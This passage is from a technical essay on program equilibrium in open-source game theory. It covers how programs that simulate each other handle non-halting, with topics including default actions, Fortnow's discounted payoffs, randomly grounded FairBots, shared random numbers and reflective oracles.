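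Recent work still makes similar assumptions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) assumes a *mutually halting* set of programs, in which every program halts against every other and against itself. This excludes FairBot, which never halts against its copy. Whether a program qualifies can also depend on what else is in the set. Suppose P cooperates with exact copies of itself and otherwise runs its opponent and returns the same result, and Q does the same with slightly different code. Each halts against itself, but P and Q simulate each other forever, so a mutually halting set can contain either one but not both.

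An older approach allows programs to run forever and assigns an action to those that do. *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1988) explored what it would mean to model rational players as computing machines. *Computability Constraints in Games* (Rubinstein, 1998) presents ideas from Binmore and Luca Anderlini about players that are Turing machines and receive descriptions of their opponents. Machines that simulate each other may never halt, so Rubinstein gives each player a default action for that case. He calls this assumption arbitrary and says it shows that the usual description of a game omits details that matter once the model includes deliberation.

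The default can determine what counts as rational play. In Rubinstein's version of the Battle of the Sexes, the players get 2 and 1 if both choose a, 1 and 2 if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose both players default to b when their machines never halt. A machine that runs its opponent and copies the result, much like FairBot, always gives a best reply. It matches the opponent's action if the opponent halts, and otherwise both machines hang and both players play b. If the two players have different defaults, no machine gives a best reply to every opponent.

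More generally, such a machine exists whenever the two defaults form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only its own action. No such machine exists in another of Rubinstein's games, where player 1's best reply to a is a, its best reply to b is c, and its default b is never a best reply. Player 2 can submit a machine that predicts player 1's machine, then plays b against a and a against c. Player 1's machine then never plays a best reply, even if it hangs, because hanging makes it play b.

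The default also changes the outcome for two simulating FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With D as the default, each owner gets $1, and either could get $2 by submitting a program that always cooperates instead. With C as the default, each gets $2 and neither can do better, because a FairBot copies any opponent that halts, and if the opponent hangs, the FairBot hangs too and both play C. So the same two programs are in equilibrium only when the default is C.

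Rubinstein doubts that we can learn much about human limits from results about uncomputable best replies. Limits on time, memory and observation seem more important. Still, the results don't depend on one unusual game. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) shows that in many repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can carry out have no best reply that a Turing machine can carry out.

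Fortnow allows any Turing machine and uses payoffs to deal with programs that never halt. A player whose program never halts gets 0. If the opponent's program halts, the opponent gets the highest payoff its action could have earned, discounted for its program's running time. A program can therefore use simulation as a threat. In one of Fortnow's games, each player names an integer and the larger one wins $100, with a tie splitting the money. The ordinary game has no equilibrium, because every number loses to a larger one. In Fortnow's version, each player submits a program that names 1 if the opponent's program has the expected code, and otherwise runs that program and names a number one higher than its output. A player who submits anything else gets 0, either by losing or by running forever, so both players name 1 and get slightly less than $50 each after the discount.

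Penalizing computation time also changes how programs that halt should play. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) finds that a game may have no Nash equilibrium when computation reduces a player's payoff. Fortnow gives the example of chess with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. If perfect play requires searching the whole game tree, discounting the payoff for the time taken makes perfect play worth less than resigning on the first move.

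### Hanging on purpose

The loser in Fortnow's chess game gets 1 so that losing is better than playing forever. If a loss gave −1 and playing forever gave 0, a program in a lost position would do best never to finish. Even a program that will eventually halt would do better to delay, because discounting shrinks losses as well as gains. Fortnow therefore requires nonnegative payoffs, which can be achieved by adding a constant to every payoff. In ordinary game theory this would be harmless, but here a larger constant means that a program loses more to discounting with every step.

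Default actions create a different way to exploit an opponent. Suppose a program that hangs counts as defecting if player 1 submitted it and as cooperating if player 2 did. If player 2 submits FairBot, player 1 can submit an endless loop. FairBot hangs while simulating the loop, so player 1 is counted as defecting and player 2 as cooperating, and player 1 gets $3. Giving both players the same default removes this particular advantage.

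A player can also profit by making the opponent hang. A program called Inspector first runs its opponent against a constant defector and then against Inspector itself. It cooperates only if the opponent defects in the first run and cooperates in the second. A program that halts in both runs can get at most $2 from Inspector, because Inspector defects if that program defects against it. Another program, Trap, reads its opponent's code, hangs if the opponent is the constant defector, and otherwise defects. Against Inspector, Trap defects at once, while Inspector never finishes its first run.

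| Convention | Trap's payoff | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only mutually halting programs, including all constant ones | not allowed | not allowed |
| Payoffs undefined if a program hangs | none | none |
| A program that hangs plays D | $1 | $1 |
| A program that hangs plays C | $3 | $0 |
| Fortnow's rule | just under $3 | $0 |

Fortnow's rule gives a player no reason to run forever but rewards it for making the opponent run forever. The programs in Fortnow's equilibria are safe because they simulate an opponent only on the inputs of the actual game, so the simulation halts if the opponent halts in the game. Inspector could protect itself against Trap by doing its second run first and defecting as soon as a run returned D.

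Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined, so Trap gains nothing in the formal model, and they separately restrict the allowed programs to prevent strategic non-halting. Without such a restriction, someone would still have to decide what happens after an unfinished match. If the players kept what they had before, a player who expected to end up with less would hang to veto the result.

Real tournaments use time limits. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, host Daniel Filan describes a Prisoner's Dilemma contest between short JavaScript programs that disqualified any program that ran too long. Under such a rule, even a program that halts can get its opponent disqualified. If it uses 99% of the allowed time and then defects, an opponent that simulates it will run out of time. The opponent can give the simulation a shorter limit and defect when that limit expires, but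 it will then also defect against slow programs that would have cooperated.

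## Can a small chance of stopping supply the missing base case?

A counter or a time limit stops a self-simulating program at a point that someone chose in advance. A program can also leave the stopping point to chance. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a FairBot that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result:

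```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    if random() < ε:
        return C
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The first test corresponds to the first round, and the simulation corresponds to looking back at the previous round.

### Probabilities with missing mass

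We can describe the output of a program that uses random numbers with two numbers: the chance c that it returns C and the chance d that it returns D. These may add up to less than 1, and the remainder, 1 − c − d, is the chance that the program never halts. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use the term *semimeasure* for probabilities that can sum to less than 1. The three earlier values are special cases: ⊥ is (0, 0), C is (1, 0) and D is (0, 1).

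The information order now compares both numbers, so (c, d) ⊑ (c′, d′) if c ≤ c′ and d ≤ d′. Moving up the order turns missing mass into C or D and never shifts probability from one action to the other. The least upper bound of a chain is the pair of limits, which still add up to at most 1. Tossing coins, running other programs and acting on their results only add and multiply probabilities, so the resulting functions are monotone and continuous, and Kleene's theorem applies. Unlike before, the rounds need not end, because a probability can keep rising forever, and the least fixed point may be reached only in the limit.

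When two grounded FairBots play each other, both have the same c and d, which satisfy

c = ε + (1 − ε)c and d = (1 − ε)d.

With ε = 0.1, the successive values of c are 0, 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, while d stays at 0. After n rounds, c is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that the chain of simulations ends within n runs. The limit is 1, so both programs halt and cooperate with probability 1. This is also the only solution of c = ε + (1 − ε)c for any ε > 0, however small, because subtracting (1 − ε)c from both sides gives εc = ε.

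The expected number of runs R satisfies R = 1 + (1 − ε)R, so R = 1/ε, which is 10 at ε = 0.1. On AXRP, Filan called this wasteful, since the program slows down as ε shrinks and proof-based FairBots have no such parameter. Oesterheld replied that a good compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the depth of the chain at random and skip the calls.

Only one of the two programs needs to be grounded. If a plain FairBot plays a grounded one, the plain program's c equals its opponent's, so the equation is the same as before and both cooperate.

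The grounded FairBots are also in equilibrium under the payoffs used so far. Suppose the opponent always halts and returns C with probability x. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and the opponent expects

2(ε + (1 − ε)x) + (1 − x) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x dollars.

This rises with x as long as ε is below one half. At ε = 0.1, a program that always defects gets $1.20 and one that always cooperates gets $2.

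If ε is exactly 0, the equations become c = c and d = d. Every pair of probabilities solves them, and the least solution is (0, 0).

### The self-opposer with a chance to stop

Give the self-opposer the same first line, so that it returns C with probability ε and otherwise runs itself and returns the other action. Then

c = ε + (1 − ε)d and d = (1 − ε)c.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives c = ε + (1 − ε)²c, so c = 1/(2 − ε). At ε = 0.1, the program returns C with probability 0.526 and D with probability 0.474. The chain always ends in a C, and each run above it swaps the result, so the program returns C when the number of swaps is even. Zero is the most likely number of swaps, which makes C slightly more likely than D.

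At ε = 0 the equations are c = d and d = c, and the solutions are all the pairs (c, c) with c at most 1/2. The least is (0, 0), which means the program never returns anything. Replacing d with 1 − c assumes that the program halts. The resulting equation, c = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − c), gives the right answer for positive ε, but at ε = 0 it gives c = 1/2. The pair (1/2, 1/2), a fair coin, is the only total solution for the self-opposer, which had no total solution among the actions.

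### Two simulations at once

Checking more than one thing about an opponent can take more than one simulation. To exploit programs that cooperate unconditionally, for example, a player might check both whether the opponent cooperates and whether it would still cooperate after a defection. In a game with three players, a program may simulate both of the others.

Suppose a program stops at once with probability ε, and otherwise runs itself twice with independent random numbers and waits for both runs. Its chance q of halting satisfies

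q = ε + (1 − ε)q².

This rearranges to (1 − q)(ε − (1 − ε)q) = 0, so the solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1 the second is 0.111. The rounds give 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107 and so on, approaching 0.111 from below, so the program runs forever with probability 8/9. Cooper and colleagues prove the same limit by showing that if one round is at or below ε/(1 − ε), the next is too. The proof of Kleene's theorem uses the same step to show that the rounds stay below every fixed point.

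Choosing the wrong solution here gives a wrong forecast about observable events. Of 1,000 runs, about 111 would ever finish, but an analyst who chose q = 1 because it leaves no missing mass would predict that all of them finish.

Each run starts 2(1 − ε) others on average, or 1.8 at ε = 0.1. Cooper and colleagues show that whenever such an average exceeds 1, the chance of halting is below 1. The least solution first reaches 1 at ε = 1/2, where the two solutions meet. The expected number of runs, R, is still infinite there, because R = 1 + 2(1 − ε)R becomes R = 1 + R, which has no finite solution. At ε = 0.6, R is 5.

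### The jump at ε = 0

A FairBot with ε equal to one in a billion is certain to cooperate with its twin, while a FairBot with ε = 0 never returns. Since the two programs are almost the same, one might take the first program's cooperation as evidence that the second would cooperate if it could finish.

But other programs are just as near. Suppose the first line stops the program with probability ε, and when it does, it returns C with probability p and D otherwise. The self-copier's chance of returning C then satisfies c = εp + (1 − ε)c, so c equals p, the value the programmer chose, for every positive ε, however small. The table compares the self-copier with three other programs: the self-opposer, the self-ignorer (which runs itself, waits and returns C), and a program that waits for two runs of itself and then returns C.

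| Program | Chance of C with the added line | Limit as ε shrinks to 0 | Value at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copier | p | p | ⊥ |
| Self-opposer | (1 − ε + εp)/(2 − ε) | 1/2 | ⊥ |
| Self-ignorer | 1 − ε(1 − p) | 1 | ⊥ |
| Waits for two runs | εp + ε²/(1 − ε), for ε below 1/2 | 0 | ⊥ |

For the self-opposer and the self-ignorer, the limit doesn't depend on p. The nearby programs approach the only total solution of each equation, which is the fair coin for the self-opposer and the action C for the self-ignorer. They don't show what the original programs would return, because those programs have no base case to stop them. For the self-copier and the FairBots, the nearby programs give different results, and the limit is just the p the programmer chose.

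When two FairBots have different first lines, the one more likely to stop has more influence, much as the shorter time limit did. Suppose the first stops with probability ε and returns C, while the second stops with probability δ and returns D. Then the first program returns C with probability ε/(ε + δ − εδ). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that probability is 0.91, and swapping the two values gives 0.09.

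The jump comes from the order in which we take two limits. After n rounds, c is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This goes to 1 if we fix ε and let n grow, but to 0 if we fix n and let ε shrink. With ε at one in a million, the chain ends within 1,000 runs only about once in 1,000 games, so someone who watches for that long will seldom see a difference from the plain FairBots.

Discounting later results removes the jump. If, as in Fortnow's discounting, each run in the chain multiplies the value of the result by a factor β, the expected discount factor is βε/(1 − β(1 − ε)). With β = 0.999, this is 0.99 at ε = 0.1, 0.50 at ε = 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 0.00001. It falls smoothly to 0 as ε does, because a result that is certain to arrive but very late is worth almost as little as one that never arrives.

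There is also no jump if an intervention has broken the loop. Let x and y be the outputs of the two grounded FairBots. The second program returns C with probability 1 after do(x = C) and with probability ε after do(x = D). As ε goes to 0, these results approach the least fixed point's answers for the plain FairBots. In general, if a program halts after k calls, adding the line to each call leaves the result unchanged with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is close to 1 for small ε. The modified program therefore approximates the original well if the original halts, but not if it loops, because over endless calls even a tiny chance of stopping is sure to take effect.

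### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues make it practical to run several simulations by having each program determine how deep to go before it simulates anything. All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on copies of the sequence with between 1 and T numbers removed from the front.

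For example, if ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, then the count is 2. A program that receives the sequence from 0.35 onwards has a count of 1, and one that receives it from 0.04 onwards has a count of 0 and acts immediately. Every simulated program has a smaller count than the program that runs it, so no chain is deeper than T.

Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs halt against each other with probability 1, even if their values of ε differ, as long as each is above 0. They still halt if one of them is replaced by a different kind of program that, roughly, doesn't simulate itself in the same game, runs only finitely many simulations, halts if those simulations halt, and removes only a bounded number of terms from the shared sequence.

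A program can halt with probability 1 and still have an infinite expected running time. With two programs, a program with count T runs both programs at every smaller count, and each of those does the same. The total number of runs is 1 at T = 0 and triples each time the count rises by 1, so it equals 3ᵀ. At ε = 0.1, each count is 0.9 times as likely as the one before but takes three times as many runs, so the average number of runs is infinite. Cooper and colleagues prove that if at least two of the programs have ε below one half, every program in the game whose own ε is below 1 has an infinite expected running time.

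Most of these runs are repeats, however. At T = 9, the average count for ε = 0.1, the two programs produce 3⁹ = 19,683 runs but only 18 different simulations, two at each smaller count. If the programs store each result and reuse it (memoization), the expected running time is finite, and it grows only polynomially in 1/ε as long as the rule for choosing an action is fast.

Each program receives the whole list of simulated moves, as if it were playing a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. This lets Cooper and colleagues carry over a *folk theorem*, a standard kind of result about which payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium. It covers any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, that minimum is $1. One player could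 therefore defect 40% of the time and get $2.40 while the other always cooperates and gets $1.20, and neither would gain by submitting a different program that halts.

Some equilibria require shared random numbers. In one of the paper's games, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

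Suppose the programs draw their random numbers separately, and the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. Suppose also that each of the other two programs gets the same result every time it simulates the first. Each then sees the defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers with probability only 9/16, and the first pirate averages 10.75 pieces. If they punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Cooperation by all three therefore isn't an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues show that, without shared randomness, no equilibrium of programs that learn about each other only by simulation can sustain three-way cooperation.

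That last result covers only programs that still halt when one of them is replaced by another program that halts on the same inputs. This condition excludes a program that punishes a bad action by looping forever.

The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't need shared random numbers. Cooperating adds $2 to the other player's payoff and defecting adds $1 to one's own, whatever the other player does. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem with separate random numbers for payoffs that add up like this.

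### Answering without running the program

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomness without any simulation. It defines an oracle, an imaginary device like the halting oracle, that answers whether a program M returns C with probability above p. M may consult the same oracle. If M always halts, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below p. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

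One version of the self-opposer queries the oracle about whether the program will return C with probability above 1/2. It returns D if the answer is yes and C if the answer is no. The probability of C can't be above 1/2, because the oracle would then always answer yes and the program would always return D. It can't be below 1/2 either, because the oracle would then always answer no and the program would always return C. So the probability must be 1/2, and the oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability. Every reflective oracle gives this program the same value, the only total solution of c = d and d = c.

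Such an oracle can exist because it can randomise at the threshold. If its answers switched sharply from no to yes, the self-opposer could have no consistent value, as happens when its only options are C and D. Kleene's construction doesn't help prove that the oracle exists, because the oracle's answers can change from no to yes as c rises and so aren't monotone. Fallenstein and colleagues instead use an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a solution but doesn't single out a least one.

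This self-opposer always halts, since it makes one oracle query and returns. The original, which runs its own code, may not. For programs that may not halt, Fallenstein and colleagues require the oracle to answer yes if c is above p and no if d is above 1 − p. If a program has c = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.8. Between those values it may give either answer, so it can assign the 0.5 probability of not halting to either action or split it between them. If ε = 0.1 and the program that waits for two runs always returns C when it halts, then c = 0.111 and d = 0, and the oracle may assign C any probability from 0.111 to 1.

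For the original self-opposer, c and d are both 0, and the oracle may answer as if the program were certain to return C. So the fair coin comes from the oracle query in the new code. A program that simulates itself forever never returns anything, so the oracle assigns the missing probability arbitrarily, and its answer doesn't predict what the program will do.

### Why several oracles can be consistent

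Now let two FairBots consult the oracle. Each asks whether the other returns C with probability above 1/2, and returns C after a yes and D after a no. Three outcomes are consistent:

- The oracle answers yes to both, and both cooperate.
- The oracle answers no to both, and both defect.
- The oracle answers each question with a fair coin, and each program cooperates half the time.

The FairBots' equations left open which solution to choose. Each outcome belongs to a different reflective oracle, so choosing a solution now means choosing an oracle. On AXRP, Filan says that whether a FairBot of this kind would work depends on the reflective oracle.

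Adding a chance ε of cooperating outright settles the matter for some programs but not others. With ε = 0.1 and the same question about 1/2, mutual cooperation is consistent, but so is each program cooperating only 10% of the time, because the oracle then answers no. If each program instead matches the *probability* that the other returns C, which it can estimate as closely as needed by querying the oracle at different values of p, then c = ε + (1 − ε)c again, so both programs cooperate under every reflective oracle.

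Fallenstein and colleagues are mainly interested in agents that follow causal decision theory, which intervene only on their own act. Such an agent builds a program that returns 1 with a probability above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. It then queries the oracle about that program instead of running the world to the end to find each action's payoff. Any other agents in the world also choose by querying the oracle, so the agents don't simulate each other endlessly.

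A reflective oracle gives an answer to the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent that waited for both payoffs had the value ⊥. Taking both boxes is dominant, so under any reflective oracle both the agent and the predictor's simulation do so. With the predictor that pays when its forecast is wrong, the agent must be indifferent between the actions, because otherwise the oracle would always pick the better one and the predictor's copy would match it. The agent therefore takes one box with probability 0.4995, the randomising solution that some decision theorists propose.

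When several such agents play a game, they always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so these agents get $1 each, while the grounded FairBots get $2 each. The oracle ends the regress, but the agents' choices still depend on their decision theory.

### Approximating an oracle

No computer can run a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is *limit-computable*. This means that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer so that the guesses approach the true one, though nobody can tell in general when they are close. Their program searches through partial oracles, which answer the first k questions to a limited precision, and tests each by running the relevant programs for k steps. If a longer run exposes a contradiction, the search goes back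 and tries another branch.

They also show that no single program can use every reflective oracle to decide whether other programs halt. This is less surprising given the freedom over missing mass, because an oracle can give the same answers about the self-copier as about a program that returns C at once. Its "yes" is therefore not evidence that anything halts.

Leike and colleagues apply the oracle to a problem about learning in repeated games. Players learn to predict one another if they assign positive probability to each other's actual strategies, a condition called a *grain of truth*. It is hard to find a rich set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the opponent defects form such a set, but adding tit for tat can put the best response outside the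 set. The class of strategies that programs can carry out with a reflective oracle includes all computable strategies and the best responses to suitable beliefs about the class itself.

If the players don't know the game either, those who always play their best response can be too cautious to learn it. Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Players who do this come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

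The original problem concerned ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the earlier paper didn't fully state or prove a solution, and they supply one. They also extend the oracle to programs with more than two outputs. The 2016 definition let the oracle answer freely at each threshold inside the missing mass, but theirs requires the oracle's answers about a program to fit one set of probabilities that add up to 1. In their known repeated games, the players reach approximate equilibria in which they act at random, although the definition of a Bayesian player doesn't require randomising.
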